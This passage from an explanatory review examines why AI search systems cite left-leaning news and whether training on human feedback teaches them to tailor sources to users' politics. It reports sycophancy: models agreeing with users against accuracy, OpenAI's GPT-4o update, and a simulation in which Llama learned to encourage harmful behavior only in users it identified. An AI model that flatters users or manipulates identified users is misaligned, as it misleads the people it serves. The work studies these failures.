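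The search engine is another possible cause, since Google and Bing also leaned left in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. But AI systems don't simply copy search results, as only 38% of the websites in the study appeared in both AI answers and ordinary search results. Dai and colleagues also tested six standard retrieval programs, which rank text by how well it matches a query, and none favored either side by more than 3%. Commercial search engines also use other factors, such as a site's popularity, so this result doesn't rule out Google or Bing as a cause. Hagar's models leaned left even when the search results were balanced, so a slanted search engine can't be the only cause.

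Publishers can also block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the crawler instructions of 3,668 news outlets. The instructions disallowed OpenAI's training crawler at 58.0% of politically neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

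By itself, this should push citations to the right. If there were 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning outlets, about 80 left-leaning and 96 right-leaning ones would remain open, so 54% of the available outlets would lean right. The real effect is probably smaller, because separate crawlers fetch pages for a user's question, and fewer outlets block those. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured access, not citations.

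Blocking AI crawlers might matter more for the quality of the sources cited. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Yet about 90% or more of the news citations in Yang's audit went to high-quality outlets, which suggests that AI systems don't just cite whatever is open.

Open access may still help some large outlets. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), Siskind, of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. Media that the think tank classified as state-aligned appeared in 57% of the answers. Siskind blames paywalls and crawler blocking at Western newspapers, which leave free outlets such as Al Jazeera easier to cite. The study varied the wording of its questions but not access to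 sources, so it can't confirm this. If Siskind is right, though, blocking could add to the apparent leftward lean in audits like Yang's, which count Al Jazeera as left-leaning.

Some publishers license their articles to AI companies, but the evidence that this affects citations is mixed. *The Atlantic* has a deal with OpenAI, and *Le Monde* allows OpenAI's crawlers but blocks others. Both are among the 20 news sites that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data, and neither is in the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* among the outlets with the same arrangement, and neither made OpenAI's top 20. OpenAI's deals are also unlikely to explain the left lean in citations, because all three providers have it and OpenAI's models had the smallest share of left-leaning citations.

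Another possible explanation is that a preference for reliable outlets produces a leftward lean as a side effect. This fits the evidence that outlet names drive the choice and that the cited outlets are of high quality, but it explains the size of the gap less well. If 60% of left-leaning outlets and 30% of right-leaning ones met a system's standard, choosing evenly among those outlets would give two left-leaning citations for every right-leaning one, far short of 20 to 1. Something else would have to widen the gap, such as the left-leaning outlets being larger or ranking higher in search. A good test would compare equally reliable outlets with different politics. Yang had scores for both reliability and politics but analyzed them separately.

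### What the evidence shows about raters

Users of AI Search Arena did much the same job as raters, so their choices are a rough test of the rater explanation. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, Yang found no significant link between the lean of the cited news and the user's choice, after accounting for answer length and number of citations. If company raters behave the same way, Δ, the score gap between a left-cited and a right-cited answer, is close to zero, and training has nothing to amplify.

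This is weak evidence against the rater explanation. Even a simple tally of 1,534 choices has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, too large to detect a majority of 51.5%, which the previous section showed can become 57% or 65% after training. Right-leaning outlets were also cited so rarely that few users can have chosen between an answer citing left-leaning outlets and one citing right-leaning outlets.

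Opposing preferences could also cancel out. If half the users picked left-cited answers 60% of the time and the other half picked them 40% of the time, the overall rate would be 50%. If 70% of a company's raters had the first group's preference, the rate among them would be 54%. Yang's data don't include the users' politics, and nobody has shown that those users resemble the raters who trained these models.

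There is better evidence that later training in general affects source preferences, since the two Llama-based models in Khan and colleagues' study ended up with different ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human raters, because Meta had given one model its usual instruction tuning, while DeepSeek had trained the other on text written by its reasoning model, R1.

Training on preferences can change a model's politics. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained copies of Llama on pairs of answers in which the preferred one was either left-leaning or right-leaning, and the model's answers to a political questionnaire moved in the chosen direction. They measured opinions, not citations, and they made the preferences partisan on purpose, so their result doesn't show what effect ordinary raters have had. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) suggests that the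 instructions given to raters, or the norms of the surrounding culture, might have unintentionally produced a political lean. Its author could not determine whether the lean came from the first stage of training or a later one.

To test how much raters contribute to the default slant, researchers could train two copies of a model on judgments of the same answers, one set from mostly Democratic raters and the other from mostly Republican ones. They would then give both copies the same search results and compare the citations. A search found no published work of this kind, so there is no measurement of how much of the default slant comes from the rater pool, and it could be none. The experiments with outlet names don't settle the question either, because a model's preference for some outlets could come from web text, from its raters or from both.

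### Which mix of sources is neutral

The studies measure these leans against different baselines. Dai and colleagues gave their models one article from each side, so an unbiased system would cite the sides equally. Aral and colleagues compared AI Overviews with Google's ordinary search results. Einarsson and colleagues compared the cited outlets' audiences with the Icelandic population. A study could also compare a system's citations with the set of outlets that meet a standard of reliability.

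The choice of reference mix can reverse the conclusion about which way a system skews. The system in the minimum-wage example cites three left outlets, two center outlets and one right outlet to everybody, for an average of −0.33. The reference mixes below are invented.

| Reference mix | Left / center / right | Average lean of the mix | The system's default slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | −0.33 |
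| Available coverage | 45% / 35% / 20% | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Audience shares | 30% / 30% / 40% | +0.10 | −0.43 |
| Reliable outlets | 50% / 40% / 10% | −0.40 | +0.07 |

Citing each side equally is the easiest standard to check, and nobody has to decide which outlets deserve trust. But it can force a system to cite a weak article when one side has no good one. Comparing citations with the available coverage isolates what the AI system adds, but it accepts any slant in the search engine. Matching audience shares reflects what the public chooses to read, although popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. Most people would want reliable sources, but somebody has to judge reliability, and those judges may lean to one side themselves.

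Conservatives have criticized current systems most strongly. The Media Research Center, a conservative media-monitoring group, argues that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media. Fox News gave as an example its own report on offensive posts from an old Reddit account belonging to Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. When asked for the latest major developments about Platner, Gemini left out the report and cited a CNN video about his authenticity. ChatGPT mentioned the posts mainly as material for Republican attack ads. Google replied that it designs Gemini to be neutral and not to favor any ideology or candidate.

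The argument behind this example is serious, though one example chosen by an interested party proves little. Outlets differ in which stories they pursue and how they tell them. If a system rarely cites conservative outlets, its users may never learn of a story that only those outlets covered, and they would see no sign that it was missing. The experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues support part of the complaint. A right-leaning article was more likely to be cited when it carried the name of a left-leaning outlet, so under its own outlet's name it lost citations that its content could have earned. Appealing to reliability ratings won't satisfy someone who thinks that the raters share the same politics.

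The best reply is that reliable outlets are not evenly spread across the political spectrum, so a system that cites both sides equally must sometimes pick the less reliable source. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, outlets with high factual ratings and neutral or left-leaning outlets were both much more likely to block OpenAI's crawler, but that is only indirect evidence of a link between politics and reliability. The Icelandic study provides more direct evidence. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs examined the sources in 187 web-search answers, and in 35% of the answers they flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The outlets they flagged most had right-leaning, nationalist audiences. In a separate national survey, the public rated those outlets among the least politically independent.

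The reviewers were social-science students, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have had pro-EU leanings. The survey makes it harder to attribute the result to their politics alone. It's also reasonable for a model to consider an outlet's name, because nobody can check a news story from an 89-word passage, and the outlet's record is useful information that the passage doesn't contain.

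The reply justifies some lean in the citations, but not every lean that a reliable-looking list might have. If two outlets are equally accurate and a system still prefers the liberal one, reliability doesn't justify the preference. If the preference disappears once accuracy is equal, the conservative complaint is about how reliable outlets are distributed across the political spectrum, and changing the raters would not fix that.

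## How training teaches a model to match sources to the user's politics

If a reward model's input hints at the rater's politics, the model can learn a different score gap, Δ, for each party, and the trained system can then cite different outlets to each party's users. Three conditions have to hold:

1. Democratic and Republican raters prefer different sources.
2. The reward model's input contains a *political cue* (a stated party, say, or partisan wording) that carries information about the rater's politics.
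3. Similar cues turn up when people use the finished system.

If only the first condition holds, the raters' differences average out into whatever default slant the pool produces.

### Partisan tastes in sources

Surveys show that Democrats and Republicans trust different outlets. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to a choice between sources. In it, 293 American adults chose between two fact-checking chatbots, each described only by five outlets it might use. One list included the *Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones*, and the other included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the chatbot with the left-leaning list, compared with 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives.

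The figure for conservatives is almost the same as the invented 35% in the two-answer example, and the figure for liberals is well above the invented 70%. But these people could judge only by the outlets, while a rater reads two whole answers, which seems to matter. In a companion experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and correct verdicts from either one generally raised their trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. The chatbot's perceived politics made a small difference, mainly for true headlines that clashed with the person's own views.

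Many people may also prefer a balanced answer to one that favors their side. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Democrats preferred more left-wing answers to charged questions and Republicans preferred more right-wing ones, but both liked neutral answers best. If the same is true of sources, raters would prefer balanced citations whichever party the cue suggests, and training would teach the model little tailoring. The two-answer model doesn't include a balanced answer, so it probably overstates tailoring wherever raters can choose one.

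### Strangers' questions and one's own

Whether a cue reveals the rater's politics depends mostly on who wrote the question. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked answers to questions that came largely from its customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) told the contractors to infer what the writer of each question wanted, and acknowledged that the contractors might be wrong (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

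A customer who asks about "job-killing wage mandates" reveals something about their own politics, but not about the politics of the contractor who judges the question. Contractors with different politics judge such questions, and the reward model averages their choices.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about hired raters in general. A model with no information about its rater can't exploit that person's quirks and can learn only what works on raters on average. The paper's main exception is raters who chat with the model themselves, because the conversation reveals something about them. Anthropic used such raters for HH-RLHF, a public dataset used in several of the studies below.

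People who rate answers to their own questions can easily meet the second condition. Search Arena, the website behind Yang's citation data, collected 12,652 votes this way. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider it essential that the person who asked also votes, because nobody else knows what the question was for. Three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

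Users also tended to vote for answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim. Users tended to favor answers that cited social media or community blogs and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. These are only correlations, and the data don't include the voters' politics, so they can't show whether Democrats and Republicans favored different outlets.

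The third condition is the easiest to meet. Users reveal their politics in how they word questions, and many systems also have *memory*, stored notes about a user that the system inserts into later conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT by adding typically Republican or Democratic statements to its memory and custom instructions, then asking eight questions on other topics. The answers followed the politics that the statements implied.

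### What a cue adds to the two-answer model

In the minimum-wage example, Democrats pick the left-cited answer 70% of the time (*a*) and Republicans pick it 35% of the time (*b*). Suppose the raters are evenly split and judge answers to their own questions, and that each question carries a cue that points to the rater's actual party 80% of the time. Then 80% of the raters with a Democratic cue are Democrats, and the left-cited answer wins

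0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 63%

of their comparisons. Among raters with a Republican cue, it wins

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 42%

The reward model therefore learns a Δ of about 0.53 for the Democratic cue and −0.32 for the Republican one. Training multiplies the starting odds by e^(Δ/β), as before. With even starting odds and β = 0.2, the system gives the left-cited answer to about 93% of users with a Democratic cue and 17% of those with a Republican one. The average of the two is 55%, which is closer to even than the 62% that the same raters would produce without a cue.

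For other pools, let *p* be the share of Democrats among the raters and *c* the share of cues that are correct. The share of Democrats among raters with a Democratic cue is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

and swapping *c* with 1 − *c* gives their share among raters with a Republican cue. The table shows how often the trained system gives the left-cited answer at β = 0.2. The average assumes equal numbers of users with each cue.

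| Democrats among raters | Cues that are correct | Users with a Democratic cue | Users with a Republican cue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (no information) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 80% | 93% | 17% | 55% |
| 70% | 50% (no information) | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 70% | 80% | 97% | 40% | 68% |
| 50% or 70% | 100% | 99% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 80% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

When the cue always matches the rater's party, every comparison with a Republican cue comes from a Republican, whether Republicans are half the raters or 30% of them. Hiring more Republicans would therefore not change which sources either party's users get, as long as the pool already has enough raters from each party for the model to learn from.

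If all the raters belong to one party, the model doesn't learn to tailor its sources this way. With only Democratic raters, for example, the answer citing left-leaning sources wins 70% of comparisons under either cue, so every user gets the same strong default slant.

If cues are 80% correct among users too, a fifth of each party's users get the treatment meant for the other party. Actual Democrats would then get the left-cited answer 78% of the time, and actual Republicans 32% of the time.

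The same calculation can be run with the smaller preferences tried earlier (53% for Democrats and 48% for Republicans), keeping the even pool and the 80% cue. A system trained at β = 0.2 then gives the left-cited answer to 60% of users with a Democratic cue and 45% of those with a Republican one. OpenAI used a much weaker penalty for InstructGPT (β = 0.02), and at that setting the formula's optimum is 98% for users with a Democratic cue and 12% for those with a Republican one.

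Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that a small group of raters can teach a model to tailor its answers to them. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who talked to it as a therapist. Only 2% of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users from details of their background and encourage their harmful behavior, while it behaved properly with the rest. The two-answer model predicts this result, because a group's share of the ratings hardly matters when a cue identifies the group very accurately.

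In another of their simulations, users asked political questions and rewarded agreement. The model inferred each user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. The model wasn't choosing sources in this experiment. The researchers also decided in advance what the simulated users would like, so the results show that such feedback can train a model to agree with users, but not how often real people give it.

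### The dispute over whether raters reward agreement

Most research on this kind of training concerns *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user even when that makes the answer less accurate or balanced. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions in which the user first described their views, for example on politics or philosophy. The models tended to pick the answer that a user with those views would prefer. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Perez and colleagues also found evidence that training on human feedback can strengthen this tendency.

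Perez and colleagues suspected that the raters' own preferences were responsible. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by analyzing 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

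Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But two kinds decreased when the researchers used the reward model from that training to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training increases agreement. They consider every pair of answers in which one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If *P* is the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer, their measure of bias is the average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over those pairs. When the reward model fits the raters well and training pressure is light, training makes the system agree more if this average is positive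 and less if it is negative.

A few pairs with strong preferences can outweigh many with slight ones in this average. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average is about −0.11, so training reduces agreement even though raters favored it in most pairs.

This bias can be positive for questions from both sides of the same debate, in which case the system learns to agree with whoever is asking. The minimum-wage example follows the same pattern, although it involves no false belief. With the 80% cue, the score gap favors left-leaning sources by 0.53 for users who seem Democratic and right-leaning sources by 0.32 for users who seem Republican.

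Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might behave this way. An agreeable answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's view. Or raters may favor answers that match their own beliefs. If so, a model should learn to agree more from people who rate answers to their own questions than from independent raters. This second explanation corresponds to the first two conditions for tailoring, but the researchers only conjecture that the two kinds of rater differ and did not test it.

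Public reward models have been tested on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average, and picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement. For the other questions, it reduced agreement. Raters can reward the correct answer to a factual question, but when the choice is between two acceptable outlets, there may be nothing to offset a preference for the one closer to the user's politics.

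The strongest challenge to the idea that raters teach models to flatter comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how agreeable each answer was in three public datasets of human ratings. The table shows their measure, in percentage points: the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last two columns cover claims with substantial evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, which are the closest to political disputes.

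| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Contested factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | +10.6 | +9.8 | +14.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +7.8 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +1.1 | +3.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation. The gaps were small overall, and often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. For claims that deserved correction, the gaps also differed between datasets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

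Small gaps can still matter after training. The two answers were often equally agreeable, which pulls the overall gap toward zero. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% in Community Alignment. If agreeableness were the only difference between two answers, the amplification formula at β = 0.2 would raise 59% to about 86% and 52.5% to about 62%. But real answers differ in many other ways, and the Meta team did not train models on these ratings.

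The two analyses of HH-RLHF therefore both found that agreeing with the user makes raters more likely to prefer an answer, and they differ mainly on how much of that is a fault. Contested claims are the most relevant to political sources, and on those claims the raters in two of the three datasets favored agreement. Those in the third did not, so this preference isn't inevitable. But the datasets differ in their questions, instructions and raters, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

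Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clearer effect when they gave already trained models information about the user. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that message's user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different user made little difference.

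That increase shows that a cue about the user can change a finished model's answers, which matters for the third condition. It doesn't show how the models came to respond to profiles. It also can't be compared directly with the gaps in the table, because it measures a change in the models' behavior, while the gaps measure raters' choices.

### User feedback in the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's later post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

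OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure the effect of the thumbs data separately.

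The people who asked the questions also rated the answers, so any political cue in a conversation would have been a cue to the rater's politics. If conservatives gave a thumbs-down to answers full of CNN links and liberals gave them a thumbs-up, the model could learn to cite CNN more to liberals than to conservatives. However, the post-mortem doesn't mention politics or sources, and it mostly describes flattery and emotional validation.

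The case also shows how such a change can get through testing. In a small trial before release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

### Tailoring without partisan raters

A model could learn to tailor its sources before anyone rates its answers. Democrats and Republicans link to different websites, which let Yang, Goel and colleagues score outlets by their audiences. A model trained on web text may learn the same association and become more likely to name a conservative outlet after conservative wording. Fine-tuning on example answers could then preserve this tendency. *Framing the Narrative* cites earlier findings that larger models and instruction-tuned models were more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political ones where the model was told the user's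 ideology. That research did not test whether the models also cited different outlets depending on the user's politics.

Hired raters can also teach a model to tailor its sources if they judge answers by what the user would want. OpenAI's contractors had to infer what the user wanted, and Anthropic's crowdworkers had to choose the answer that was more helpful to the person asking. A Democratic rater might reasonably decide that someone complaining about "job-killing wage mandates" would rather read the *Wall Street Journal* than *Mother Jones*.

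Suppose every rater is a Democrat, and they choose the left-cited answer 60% of the time for users who sound liberal and 45% of the time for users who sound conservative. At β = 0.2, the trained system would give that answer to 88% of the liberal-sounding users and 27% of the conservative-sounding ones. Training on a one-party pool's choices can therefore produce tailoring if the raters adjust those choices to the user. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues describe were about understanding the request and did not ask raters to match anyone's politics.

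An AI judge can do the same thing, because it reads the user's question along with the answers. Whether it does depends largely on its rubric, the written criteria it applies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

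The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with an AI judge. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasized the value and another emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasized the values and 36.9% with those that emphasized their opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. But the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

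A reward model may learn to favor sycophancy even when the AI judge that supplies its training data is told to avoid it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the choices of Google's Gemma, which judged answers by Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model scored answers higher for being sycophantic.

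### From agreement to sources

The evidence from Perez, Sharma, Shapira, Williams, Bhattacharjee and their colleagues is about agreement or other ways of pleasing users. Neither that evidence nor OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows that training on feedback makes a model cite different outlets to liberals and conservatives.

A model trained to agree with users is likely to cite some sources that share their politics, because an answer that takes the user's side needs pages that support it, and sympathetic outlets are more likely to publish them. In a system like GopherCite, which wrote each candidate answer from a single page, picking the most agreeable answer would also pick its source. A reward model that receives domain names as input, as WebGPT's did, could learn to favor outlets that match the user's politics even when the claims in the answers stay the same.

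But a system can agree with each user without citing partisan sources. It could tell a conservative that minimum-wage increases reduce employment and tell a liberal that they don't, citing the Associated Press both times. The search engine also limits what training can do, because a system can't cite a partisan outlet that its search didn't return.

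## How a user's politics reaches the citations, and what experiments have found

A conservative and a liberal who ask an AI search system about the minimum wage may get different sources because they worded the question differently or because the system guessed their politics. In either case, the system may have searched for different things, received different pages, or picked different pages from the same results. Differences that come only from the wording of the question are not per-user tailoring.

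### What the user's words reveal

People on opposite sides of a debate often ask different questions. If a conservative asks how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and a liberal asks how many people it would lift out of poverty, good answers will cite different pages. One list may lean right and the other left even if the system isn't tailoring sources to each user's politics.

But wording can also be a political cue. "Job-killing wage mandates" means roughly the same policy as "the minimum wage", but using the loaded phrase suggests the user's politics. If the system cites conservative outlets because it infers from the phrase that the user is conservative, it is tailoring, but a search engine could return the same outlets just by matching the words. An outsider who sees only the finished answer can't tell which happened, so most experimenters keep the question fixed and put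 the cue somewhere else, such as an earlier message or a stored memory.

Current systems can infer a user's politics well from such cues. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. In most conversations, the user mentioned an opinion during small talk, for instance on abortion, then asked about the same topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. Finally, the user asked the system to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. The systems placed the users' general ideology correctly, even though the users never named a party.

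That shows what a system can infer when asked, but not that it makes the same inference unasked or acts on it. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved toward every user's view, while xAI's Grok 4.3 moved toward conservatives only. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. All six systems adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of adapting.

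Timoneda measured the positions AI systems took, not the sources they cited. The most relevant result for sources is that Grok also adapted its answers on gun control to users who had talked only about abortion. If a system chose sources the same way, a remark about abortion could change which outlets it cites on the minimum wage.

A cue can also come from memory. Hagar cites Jain and colleagues, who found that stored memories, like explicit prompts, can make models more sycophantic. But the system has to store the cue first, and it may not do so equally for both sides. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* reports difficulty getting ChatGPT to remember conservative opinions. In the Democratic account, ChatGPT saved the user's support for abortion rights after eight messages, and their support for gun control and for diversity programs after one message each. In the Republican account,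 it saved nothing at first after 11 messages in favor of gun rights. It responded with counterarguments to another 20 messages against diversity programs and 10 expressing concern about vaccines, and saved those views only when the researchers told it to.

With one account per side, this could be due to chance or to a difference in how the researchers argued. If it is typical, though, a system with memory would have more information about liberals than about conservatives.

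### Search queries and retrieval

The system usually turns the user's question into a search query. If two users ask the same question but the system adds "conservative analysis" to one query because of a stored memory about that user, any resulting difference in sources is tailoring. If the system forwards each user's own words, as GopherCite did, the difference comes from the users' wording. None of the experiments in this section measured how often systems adjust their queries to a user's politics.

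The search can also respond to the query's politics, whoever wrote it. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested six retrieval programs, or retrievers. Five were dense retrievers, which turn the query and every article into lists of numbers and return the articles whose numbers are closest to the query's. The sixth, BM25, is an older method that looks for matching words.

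The researchers used about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. An AI model then wrote 3,723 pairs of search queries. Both queries in a pair took the same angle on the same story, but one leaned left and the other right. For example, one pair was about a proposal to raise the US federal minimum wage to $10.10. The left-leaning query was whether this is a fair way to reduce inequality and lift nearly a million people out of poverty, and the right-leaning one was whether it would spread job losses unfairly and eliminate about 500,000 opportunities for workers.

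For each query, Tang and colleagues calculated the lean of the top ten results:

(right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

They then subtracted the left-leaning query's score from the right-leaning query's. The average gap was positive for all six retrievers, so each tended to return articles that matched the query's politics. But the gaps were small, from 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the largest gap equals one such replacement in every four or five pairs of searches, and the smallest equals one in every nine.

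Partisan vocabulary explained little of this. After the researchers controlled for it, the gaps were still between 0.018 and 0.038. They also tried 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums, one where people ask liberals questions and one where they ask conservatives, and used AI classifiers to judge each writer's politics. All six retrievers again favored the writer's side when the researchers counted only relevant articles. Vocabulary mattered more here, and controlling for it left a clear gap in only three of the five dense retrievers.

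These results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues, who found that standard retrieval programs barely favored either side. A retriever can treat both sides evenly when the query is neutral but favor one side when the query leans that way.

Most of what Tang and colleagues measured isn't tailoring in the strict sense, because a retriever receives only the query and no other information about the user. The two minimum-wage queries are about different effects of the same proposal, and a page about job losses is a reasonable result for a query about job losses. The researchers say that adapting results to a user isn't inherently harmful, but they are concerned about results that systematically confirm what the user already believes. It becomes tailoring when the AI system itself puts the slant into the query, because the results then reflect the system's inference about the user.

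### Choosing from the same search results

When the question and the search results are identical, any difference in citations that follows the user's politics has to come from the system. Hagar created these conditions with five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, including whether fraud was likely to affect the outcome and which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles whatever the model searched for. Nine were split evenly among left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets, and the tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim. The models saw each article's title and a short excerpt, and could open the full text.

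Just before the question, Hagar inserted a short memory that the user would not see, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar tested nine memories and a condition with none. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question ten times in every condition, for 3,000 trials. Each answer with a memory had a matching answer without one, from the same model and with the articles in the same order.

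The score is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones among the first three citations, divided by the number of articles counted. The table shows how much each memory changed the score on average. Positive numbers are shifts to the right.

| What the memory said about the user | Change in lean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies as a Republican | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
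| Identifies as a Democrat | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Works as a college professor | −0.04 | −0.074 to −0.001 |
| Works as a real estate broker | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Distrusts the mainstream media | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | +0.013 | −0.025 to 0.051 |

The Republican memory had the same effect as replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one out of five answers. The Democratic memory had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant compared with no memory, but Hagar found a detectable leftward shift (−0.052) when he compared it with the houseplant memory. The difference between the Republican and the Democrat, the measure of tailoring defined earlier, is 0.16, compared with 0.67 in the invented minimum-wage example.

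Hagar suggests that the Republican memory may have had more effect because the models already leaned left without a memory, so a Democratic one had less room to move them further. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* hints at the same pattern. ChatGPT's answers to a user with no stated politics were most similar in wording to its answers to a user with Democratic views in the custom instructions.

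OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest case. Its citations started at −0.36, the furthest left of the six. The Democratic memory made no difference on average, so a Democrat would still get a list averaging −0.36. The Republican memory moved the citations right by 0.24, so a Republican would get a list averaging about −0.12, much like what the conservative got from the imaginary system with both faults.

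The two occupations test whether a model infers politics from a less direct cue. In US voter records, professor is one of the most Democratic occupations and real estate broker one of the most Republican. But both memories moved the citations slightly to the left, and neither effect was significant. The models may not have inferred a party from the job, or may have inferred one and not used it. A job is much weaker evidence of someone's politics than the opinions that Timoneda's users expressed.

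### When the memory names an outlet

The largest effects by far came from memories saying that the user liked to read a particular publisher. When the memory named a left-leaning or center publisher, that publisher was about 33 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations, and for right-leaning publishers the increase was 39 points. With GPT-6 Luna, the share of answers citing the right-leaning publisher near the top rose from 8% to 58%.

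The two companies' models reached this result in different ways. Without a memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so the preferred publisher was often already in the answer, and adding the memory mostly moved it up the list. The GPT models cited only about three without a memory, and adding one brought in publishers they would otherwise have left out. A user who reads the whole answer would notice a bigger change with GPT.

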